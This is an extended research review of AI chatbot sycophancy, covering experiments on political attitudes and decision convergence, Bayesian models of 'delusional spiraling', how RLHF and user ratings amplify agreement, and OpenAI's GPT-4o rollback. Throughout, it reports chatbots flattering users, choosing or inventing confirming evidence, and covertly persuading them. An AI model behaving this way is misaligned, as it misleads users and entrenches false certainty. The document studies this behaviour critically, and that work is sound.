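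The gun licence example suggests a limit, however. Each new favourable study doubles the supporter's odds, but hearing about the same study again should change nothing. Once the chatbot has presented all three, a careful supporter stays at 92%. The spiral continues only if the chatbot keeps finding new material or the user mistakes repetition for new evidence.

A chatbot may also agree more when it has more information about the user, although in the study by MIT and Penn State the added information affected political explanations only when the model could infer the user's politics.

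The best evidence on how long chatbots' effects last concerns other kinds of influence. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, the loss of confidence lasted for up to 21 days after a conversation with a chatbot. The study found no strengthening of attitudes, so it could not measure whether strengthening lasts.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the longest political experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice mode and most other features of a commercial product, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the platform for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

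In the first group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's own position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, but ended with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. In a side test before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave both sides or quietly favoured social media.

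| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income | 0.034 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |
| Conversation with a slant toward social media | 0.17 |
| The same, three weeks later | 0.10 |

The researchers also expressed the first two results as votes on a hypothetical payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument would move the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation would move it by 21 points. The gap is partly due to timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. But even among people whose chats had offered an opening to argue for basic income in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was only 0.10.

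There was no sign that the covert effect built up over time. Weekly surveys showed no upward trend. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most chances to raise the subject later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views did not shift any more. In the side test, however, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, so influence from a conversation about the topic itself can fade rather slowly.

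The experiment is only an indirect guide to what months of agreement would do, partly because it tested occasional asides more than repeated persuasion. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform partway through. When it did come up, the sentences that mentioned it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

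A covert persuader also has only one subject and must wait for a chance to raise it, whereas a sycophantic chatbot can agree with whatever opinion the user brings up, whether about taxes or immigration.

Users also react differently to disagreement and agreement. Even the restrained instruction made participants slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed agreement and didn't recognise it as bias. Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that pushed against people's views, and measured how far those views moved toward the other side. This measure wouldn't detect a change in people who stayed on the same side but became much more certain, which a chatbot could also cause.

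Their finding that people seldom talk politics with chatbots does apply to agreeable ones. They cite figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only 0.51% were about elections or voting. At the first rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have four or five about politics in eight weeks. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues measure what happens once such a conversation takes place, so they overstate the effect on a typical user, though perhaps not on the few people who discuss politics with a chatbot every day.

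A direct test would give people an agreeable or a neutral chatbot for months and track both extremity and certainty on many issues. The nearest equivalent is a set of five preregistered studies by Ibrahim and colleagues about relationships with friends and family. The studies had 3,075 participants, and one ran for three weeks with a sample representative of the US population. They found that chatbots that affirm their users change how people approach their closest relationships, and that dealing with other people feels more effortful and less satisfying over time. This is some reason to take repeated agreement seriously in politics too, although people probably return to a quarrel with a partner more often than to a political issue such as gun control.

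## Can advice that flatters still bring opposed people closer?

Advice that flatters can bring opposed people closer, at least in choices about money and fairness. In a 2026 experiment, people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to a default chatbot, although it mostly argued for whatever each of them already favoured. Theory predicts that people who take such advice at face value will move further apart, and a second experiment found that a default chatbot made people surer of wrong answers. The effect seems to depend largely on whether people allow for the flattery.

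### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which Conlon and Schwardmann revised in October 2026, covers about 1,500 Americans and 30 decisions. The decisions include splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, working out a tax bill and sharing $3 with a stranger. The economists took all 30 from an earlier research project, so they couldn't pick ones that suited a particular result.

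Each participant did ten tasks. In each, they first said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In about a third of the tasks, they then decided on their own. In the rest, they talked for about three minutes with either a default chatbot or a more sycophantic one before deciding. The two chatbots had the same instructions except for one sentence, which told the sycophantic one to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

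To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's side. The measure seems sound, since human raters agreed with the language model 79% of the time and with one another only 73% of the time.

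Without a chatbot, the two camps' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth, with both camps moving by about the same amount. The more sycophantic chatbot, which took the participant's side in 77% of its arguments, reduced the gap by only 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra sycophancy therefore eliminated the convergence without pushing the camps further apart.

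Two of the published conversations illustrate the difference between the default and sycophantic chatbots. Both participants were leaning toward contributing little to a shared fund, which the researchers would multiply by 1.2 and split among three people. The default chatbot agreed that holding back was tempting, suggested a moderate contribution and worked out the payoffs when asked. That participant put in $1.61 out of $3. The sycophantic chatbot told the other participant to trust their instincts, and that participant put in nothing.

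The figure of 0.22 is probably somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offer only two options, such as cooperating or defecting, and on these, random changes of mind tend to bring the camps together. When the researchers used participants' stated certainty instead of those choices, the convergence fell to 0.13. Random changes can't explain all of the convergence, though, because the default chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer.

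The May 2026 version of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* described AI advice as "depolarizing" choices. The October revision uses "convergence", which is the better word because the experiment didn't measure party loyalty or feelings toward the other side.

When the economists described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, few predicted the result. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82% expected it to drive choices apart, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. Just six predicted the whole pattern, in which the default chatbot brings people closer and extra sycophancy counteracts this effect.

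### Is the chatbot in the experiment typical?

The result would have little bearing on everyday use if the default chatbot were unusually restrained, so the researchers sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages (one for each leaning on each task) to 102 other models from 17 companies. The default chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and the more sycophantic version was far more sycophantic than existing models. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

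This comparison covers only first replies to a new user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* found that a stored profile of the user can make some models considerably more sycophantic when they give personal advice. A chatbot that someone has used for months may therefore be closer to the experiment's sycophantic version than the comparison suggests.

User demand could also lead companies to make their chatbots more sycophantic, but participants showed none. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower for usefulness (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and enjoyment (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this was only marginally significant. The choice of model affected usefulness ratings more, with GPT-5.2 scoring 0.18 points higher than GPT-4o.

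When the researchers asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about the current task or a later one, participants more often wanted help with complex tasks and those with a right answer, and less often with moral tasks. So they did not seek advice mainly where it did the least to bring them together.

### The two policy questions

Only two of the 30 tasks involved giving an opinion on public policy. In one, participants said how strongly they supported a bipartisan bill that would raise every US household's income by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. In the other, they said how much the government should spend, up to $1 million, to cure a disease that would otherwise make 100 people ill for a month.

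About 500 people did each of these tasks across the three conditions, too few for a reliable estimate from either task alone. The researchers grouped both with six other tasks they class as moral, such as sharing money with a stranger. Across those eight, the default chatbot brought the camps closer by 0.07 standard deviations and the sycophantic one pushed them apart by 0.08, but neither effect was statistically significant. Results on the moral tasks also didn't differ significantly from those on the other tasks, so the data are compatible with as much convergence on moral questions as on the others, or with none. The specialists had predicted the most divergence on the moral tasks.

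Neither policy question was much like a dispute over guns or abortion. Both were hypothetical, and participants had no party line to defend because the bill was bipartisan. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views on subjects tied to identity. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about political views, though it is good evidence about how people use flattering advice.

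### Why did people converge?

The most likely reason is that the chatbot told people things they hadn't considered. Even in the default chatbot's slanted advice, a substantial minority of the arguments supported the other side. In conversations with this chatbot, opposed participants ended up closer when it raised a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more checkable facts. On tasks with a right answer, they also ended up closer when it mentioned a number near that answer.

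Other explanations fit the evidence less well. People who chatted for longer didn't converge more, so time to think alone doesn't explain the convergence. Supportive arguments didn't make opposing ones more effective, which they should have done if flattery helped people accept criticism. And if obvious flattery had made people suspicious enough to reconsider, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, but it produced less. However, the evidence on what was said in the conversations is only correlational, because participants' own messages influenced the chatbot's replies.

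The more sycophantic chatbot did drive people's confidence that the right choice lay on their side apart, by 0.12 standard deviations, though their choices didn't diverge. On tasks with no right answer, it also made people more certain of their decisions than the default chatbot did. These results, which an experiment that recorded only choices would have missed, are closer to Rathje and colleagues' finding that sycophantic chatbots raise certainty more than extremity.

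### The case for expecting the opposite

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that sycophancy has a more harmful effect. They model a user who has seen a little evidence, *d*₀, and is considering several hypotheses. The user tells the chatbot one of them, *h\**, and the chatbot replies with new evidence, *d*₁.

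An honest chatbot ignores *h\** and picks its evidence from the real world. As the evidence accumulates, the user comes to favour whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth, because that one predicts the evidence best. A sycophantic chatbot instead picks the kind of evidence one would expect to see if *h\** were true. The user doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule as usual:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

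In words, the new belief in each hypothesis is proportional to the old belief multiplied by how well the hypothesis predicts the new evidence.

Averaged over all the hypotheses users might state and all the evidence the chatbot might return, belief after the conversation is *p*(*h* | *d*₀), the same as before it. This is because the chatbot draws its evidence from the users' own hypotheses, so each piece turns up exactly as often as users already expected. Users as a group learn nothing, but each user keeps seeing evidence that fits *h\** and grows more confident in it. This happens even without wishful thinking, as long as users treat selected evidence as a fair sample, the same mistake as in the gun licence example.

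To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play a game based on a classic psychology experiment. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. They stated a guess and their confidence in it, received another sequence from GPT-5.1, and guessed again, for three rounds in all. In this kind of game, many people first guess that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot can confirm this guess by offering 8-10-12 or contradict it by offering 2-8-14, since both sequences fit the true rule.

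| Sequences from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot, no instruction on what to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. The default chatbot's results were close to those of a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses, and both left people more confident.

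In a fifth condition, researchers told GPT-5.1 to praise participants' thinking but didn't specify which sequences to give. In this group, 11.8% of participants found the rule, so praise did no visible harm beyond that of the default chatbot. As with the one-sided facts in the gun-control research, the chatbot's choice of evidence seems to be what matters.

The discovery rates are less certain than the confidence results. With roughly 100 people in each condition, 5.9% is about six people. The rates for confirming and contradicting sequences (8.4% and 14.1%) weren't statistically different, although the researchers had predicted a difference. Also, 16% of participants who saw random sequences quit before the final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. The changes in confidence are too large for these problems to explain.

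Contradicting people helped less than giving them random numbers. One possible reason is that the sequence 2-8-14 rules out steps of two but still rises in equal steps, so a participant can replace one wrong rule with another that is almost the same.

The game is also a harder test than most conversations about politics. Participants did not already know the rule and had no other source of evidence, whereas someone who asks about gun licences has usually heard some of the opposing case. The default chatbot in the 30 decisions also volunteered some opposing arguments. A default chatbot can therefore mislead in one setting and help in another, depending on how much contrary evidence reaches the user.

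### Two people and one adviser

A worked example shows how much depends on whether people discount the advice they hear. A supporter gives a policy a 60% chance of working, and an opponent gives it a 40% chance. The policy does in fact work. Their adviser answers honestly half the time, and those answers are right 70% of the time. The other half of the time, it repeats whatever the user is leaning toward.

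Because the policy works, the supporter hears "it works" with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

If the policy didn't work, the supporter would still hear this with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

A supporter who knows how the adviser behaves treats "it works" as weak evidence. The supporter starts with odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.85/0.65 gives about 1.96 to 1, a probability of 66%. A supporter who thinks the adviser is honest would instead multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3 and get 3.5 to 1, or 78%.

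The supporter hears "it doesn't work" only when the adviser is honest, so this answer deserves full weight. Either kind of supporter therefore multiplies their odds by 0.3/0.7, which gives about 0.64 to 1, or 39%. The same steps for the opponent, who starts with odds of 0.67 to 1, complete the table.

| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Belief afterwards, allowing for flattery | Belief afterwards, at face value |
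|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter hears "it works" | 85% | 66% | 78% |
| Supporter hears "it doesn't work" | 15% | 39% | 39% |
| Opponent hears "it works" | 35% | 61% | 61% |
| Opponent hears "it doesn't work" | 65% | 34% | 22% |

Each person's expected belief is the average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely they are. If both people allow for flattery, the supporter's expected belief is 0.62 and the opponent's is 0.43, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.19. If both treat the advice as honest, the supporter rises to 0.72 and the opponent falls to 0.36, so the gap grows to about 0.36. The trusting opponent ends up further from the truth on average, even though half of the adviser's answers are honest.

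An adviser who was always honest would have narrowed the gap to 0.17, so flattery leaves the two people further apart than honesty would, even when both know how often the adviser echoes them. In this example, their estimate of how often it does so also has to be nearly right for the gap not to grow. The adviser echoes them half the time. If they think it does so only a quarter of the time, the gap grows to 0.26, and it grows whenever their estimate is below about 46%.

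*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* includes a more general model with the same logic. The adviser has some information about the best choice and shifts its advice toward the user's side by an amount *s*. The user expects a shift of *e* and subtracts it. If *g* is the original gap between the two people and *w* is the weight they give to the advice, the gap changes on average by

*w* × [2(*s* − *e*) − *g*].

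When users know how much flattery to expect, *s* equals *e* and the gap shrinks by *w* × *g*, however large the flattery is. The gap grows only if the unexpected part of the flattery is more than half the original gap. Flattery does less harm here than in the example above because users can subtract a shift of known size and recover the adviser's actual view, whereas nobody can tell which of the example's answers are echoes.

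The weight *w* is small for people who are already sure of their views, so the gap should barely widen or narrow for them. This might be one reason default chatbots have had so little effect on opinions about familiar political issues.

There is some evidence that people discount flattery. Among participants who used AI at least weekly, the default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among those who used it less often. Experience may have taught the regular users to expect flattery. But they also found the conversations more useful, and they may be better at getting information from a chatbot. The experiment didn't measure how much flattery participants expected.

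There is more reason to doubt that people discount flattering advice when the topic is politics, because participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw no bias in sycophantic chatbots.

### People who expect flattery can still go wrong

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue that even a perfectly rational person who knows about sycophancy is at some risk. They simulated a user who wants to know whether, for example, vaccines are safe, and starts undecided at 50%.

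In each round, the user states an opinion, chosen at random with probability equal to their confidence in it, so someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. With some fixed probability, it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever claim best supports the user's opinion and making one up if necessary. Otherwise, it reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random. The user then updates their belief based on the reply.

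The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer, which they call a catastrophic spiral.

A user who assumed that the chatbot was impartial almost never spiralled when it was, but spiralled half the time when every reply was sycophantic. In that extreme case, the replies contain no information about vaccines, and the outcome depends on the first opinion the user happens to voice. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. Spirals became rarer but didn't disappear when the researchers stopped the chatbot from inventing evidence, because it could still choose which true fact to mention.

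The researchers then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out from its replies how sycophantic it is. This user spiralled far less often. When 10–50% of replies were sycophantic, the user still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels of sycophancy, the rate fell because the flattery became obvious. For this wary user, a chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous than one that could make things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

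Such spirals can't happen very often to someone who understands the chatbot. A person whose probabilities are accurate is wrong about 1% of the time when 99% sure, so the spiral rate can't be much above 1% when averaged over all the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible. But as Chandra and colleagues point out, even a small percentage of a billion users is a lot of people.

This is compatible with the convergence in the 30 decisions. People can move closer to agreement on average while a few become certain of something false, and an experiment with three-minute conversations isn't designed to find those few.

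Real people are also less careful than the simulated user. Two men mentioned in the paper, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and kept spiralling anyway. Their cases show that suspicion isn't always enough to stop a spiral, though we can't learn from the simulation how common such cases are.

### What would reconcile the studies

In the experiments on both choices and political attitudes, a chatbot told to flatter did more to keep people apart than a default one. The results differ mainly in the effect of the default chatbot, which brought opposed people closer on the 30 decisions but made no significant difference to extremity in the gun-control experiment.

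Cheng and colleagues' study doesn't help explain this difference because, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, it has no condition without advice. It shows that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict than one with a chatbot instructed not to be sycophantic.

The subject matter probably explains some of the remaining difference. Someone splitting $1,000 between savings and stocks can learn something useful in three minutes, while most Americans have heard the main arguments about guns many times. But the default chatbot also produced convergence on tasks with no right answer (0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 on those with one), so convergence doesn't require a factual answer. Identity may matter more, since changing your mind about abortion may feel like letting down your side in a way that changing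 an investment doesn't.

To find out, researchers would need to run the 30-decision design on divisive political issues. Participants would state their leaning and how often they expect the chatbot to take their side, then talk to a default chatbot, a sycophantic one or none. Researchers would then measure participants' positions and certainty, and compare how often they expected the chatbot to agree with how often it did. If discounting flattery protects people, those who expect the most flattery should converge the most, and correcting the expectations of a random half should increase convergence among people who had underestimated it.

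Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are running a multi-stage experiment to test how people respond to different levels of sycophancy and whether companies could adjust it for different users. This addresses part of the question, but the researchers are focusing on economically important decisions, so its political side would still need a separate study.

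## Do users prefer agreement, and does that preference shape the chatbots?

People tend to rate a chatbot lower when it contradicts them. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so users' preferences probably explain some of the sycophancy that researchers measure. But the preference for agreement seems to have a limit. In two experiments, making an already agreeable chatbot more sycophantic did not make people approve of it more. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered people too openly.

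### How a slight preference becomes a habit

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, companies refine it. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Nobody can rate every reply a chatbot might give, so the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a score, *r*. If raters prefer reply A to reply B with probability *p*, the scores should satisfy

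*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Equal scores mean raters are split evenly, and a bigger lead for A means more of them prefer it. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose a user says that gun licences should be compulsory, and the chatbot has two equally well-written replies, one that agrees with the user and one that presents both sides. If 55 out of 100 raters pick the agreeing reply, the odds in its favour are 55 to 45, or 1.22 to 1, so it scores 0.20 higher on a log-odds scale.

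Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how training on such a gap changes a chatbot's replies. In their idealised model, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by *e* raised to the power of *β* times the score gap, where *β* is how strongly the company trains toward high scores. With this gap, each additional unit of *β* multiplies the odds by 1.22. A chatbot that initially sided with the user half the time would end up as follows.

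| Training strength (*β*) | Replies that side with the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

The raters never favoured agreement by more than 55 to 45, but the trained chatbot can agree almost every time. If raters slightly prefer the balanced reply, the same arithmetic pushes the chatbot towards balance instead. Training also produces less agreement when the model rarely agrees to begin with. At a strength of 10, a model that sided with the user 1% of the time would rise to only about 7%.

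Balancing the raters politically wouldn't solve the problem. As Shapira and colleagues point out, raters can favour agreement both with users who support a position and with users who oppose it. The reward model then learns to score agreement highly, whichever side the user is on.

Raters dislike crude flattery, but that may not stop training from making a chatbot more agreeable. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are mild, and raters prefer each of these to a balanced reply 60% of the time. The tenth is grovelling, and 99% of raters reject it. The agreeing replies then score slightly lower on average than the balanced one, so very light training makes the chatbot agree less. Heavier training eliminates the grovelling but keeps the mild agreement, which still beats the balanced reply, so the chatbot ends up agreeing more.

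### What raters actually reward

The idea that ratings cause sycophancy draws heavily on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and had GPT-4 label how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. However, no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthfulness.

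The effects of training were also mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but others were present before it started. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of several replies, two forms decreased. The reward model scored a persuasive endorsement of a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement.

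Later work suggests that the preference for agreement exists but varies by question. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

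*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reexamines human ratings of chatbot replies in three datasets. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used a language model to grade how agreeable each reply was. The first dataset is the Anthropic one that Sharma and colleagues used. The second, Chatbot Arena, contains votes by members of the public on replies to their own questions. The third, Community Alignment, contains judgments collected from five countries to capture differences in values. The table shows how often raters chose the more agreeable reply minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

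| What the user claimed | Anthropic dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the figures weaken the simple explanation that raters teach chatbots to flatter. The two replies were most often equally agreeable, and raters often favoured agreement when the user was right.

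These figures are less reassuring than they look, though. If we leave out ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In the example above, 55% was enough. Raters also clearly preferred agreement on contested moral claims, which come closest to political opinions, in two of the three datasets. But the more agreeable replies may have been better in other ways, and the researchers didn't train a model on these ratings to test the effect.

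Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own messages reward agreement more than independent raters do, because the mistakes in those messages are their own. The large preference in Chatbot Arena for agreement with invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but Chatbot Arena differs from the other datasets in too many other ways to settle the question.

### Agreement without human raters

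Companies also use language models as judges in place of human raters, and these models may also reward agreement. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking schemes for 20 desirable qualities. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the scheme for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated users' views, and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

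They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each scheme and on its opposite. All 20 schemes produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites, by an average of 3 percentage points, and the gap grew throughout training. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose the 20 qualities for their likely link to sycophancy. Qualities picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

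Information about the user had a larger effect. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Ratings may have made the models responsive to such information, but a company can reduce this effect without changing the ratings, for instance by withholding the profile when the model needs to correct the user.

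Sycophancy could arise even if nobody rewarded agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents an economic model in which users check an answer less carefully when it confirms what they already thought. A supporter of gun licences, for example, might look up a statistic that counts against licensing but accept a favourable one without checking. Staying close to the user's expectations would then help a chatbot avoid getting caught in errors.

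### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback going wrong is the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, as well as more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought the button data had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour more agreeable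 replies. It didn't publish a test that isolates the effect of each change.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the test results and released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

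By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and test some updates with volunteers first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

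The episode supports both sides of the argument about what users want. People in the trial liked the more sycophantic model, and their approval helped get it released, but user feedback also helped force its withdrawal within days. One explanation is that a thumbs-up rates a single reply, and a compliment that pleases once can become irritating or worrying when every reply contains one.

### Liking, trusting and choosing again

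Experiments on what users prefer seem to conflict, largely because they compare different chatbots. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) is the most useful recent one because it includes a default chatbot. It compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be "objective" (putting accuracy ahead of agreement), mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On factual questions, a user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the default with 60%, the mildly sycophantic version with 45% and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%.

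The researchers then had 200 people discuss content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective chatbot 3.66 on average for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were less satisfied with the objective chatbot than with any other version and trusted it less than the default (3.73 against 4.26), although it was the hardest to talk out of a correct answer.

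Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. With about 50 people per group, the study could have missed a small difference, but the gaps between the objective chatbot and the default were large enough to detect. The default was already quite sycophantic. In tests with two possible answers, it chose the answer matching the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would do so half the time.

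This pattern explains much of the conflict with earlier studies. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a default one, as Naveed and Fain did, and participants liked the sycophantic one slightly less. People seem to dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra agreement.

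They may also dislike the way a chatbot contradicts them. Naveed and Fain instructed the objective chatbot to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so they can't tell whether its low ratings reflect its manner or its disagreement. Another 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly across versions. The ratings in the policy discussions are therefore weak evidence of which chatbot is most useful.

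People may rate a chatbot highly without choosing to use it again. In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The other 45% preferred a chatbot that offered several perspectives or challenged them. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

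Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, though the effects were modest. Trust can therefore bring people back to a chatbot that gives them poor advice, and a company that measures only return visits might mistake those visits for evidence that the advice is good.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* reports a survey of a roughly representative global sample of more than 2,000 people. Of these, 44.5% said AI makes them more certain about their important beliefs, compared with 38.5% for social media. Only 4.8% said AI makes them doubt those beliefs, compared with 13.9% for social media. These figures don't show that flattery caused the certainty, because someone who checks a true belief and finds good evidence for it should also become more certain.

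In the same research, 77.4% agreed that AI should offer alternative viewpoints or corrections when users discuss inaccurate topics, while 37% named validation and understanding as a main benefit of using it. These answers are compatible because people can want a chatbot to correct inaccurate claims without wanting it to argue against their own view of gun control, and they may picture someone else receiving the correction. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* omits the condition about inaccurate topics when it reports that 77% of people wish AI did a better job of providing alternative viewpoints.

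Some people also trust chatbots without trusting the companies that build them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers seven rounds of research with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 55% trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust the companies that make them. People who suspect a company's motives may therefore still take its chatbot's agreement at face value.

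### Does competition push chatbots toward flattery?

Users' preference for agreement could shape chatbots through competition. Companies need users to come back, so competition should reward the most agreeable chatbot. *Designed to Agree* even calls the reinforcement of beliefs "a retention strategy", but gives no evidence that companies intend it as one.

*Could Artificial Intelligence undermine constructive disagreement?* (Rozado, 2025) makes a more careful version of the argument and reports an informal test. In 2,400 simulated conversations about everyday subjects such as travel and relationships, the user objected to the chatbot's first answer, and another language model judged whether the chatbot's response contained flattery. The rate of flattery ranged from about 10% in some models to more than 50% in others, and newer models such as GPT-4.1 tended to flatter more than older ones.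 Rozado suggests that companies' growing reliance on user feedback explains the trend.

The test can't show why the models differed, and the trend may not be general. Conlon and Schwardmann found newer models no more sycophantic than older ones. Both results could be right, because Conlon and Schwardmann measured which arguments a model raised in its first reply, whereas Rozado looked for praise after an objection. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* finds little evidence that market forces or users' choices are making sycophancy more harmful.

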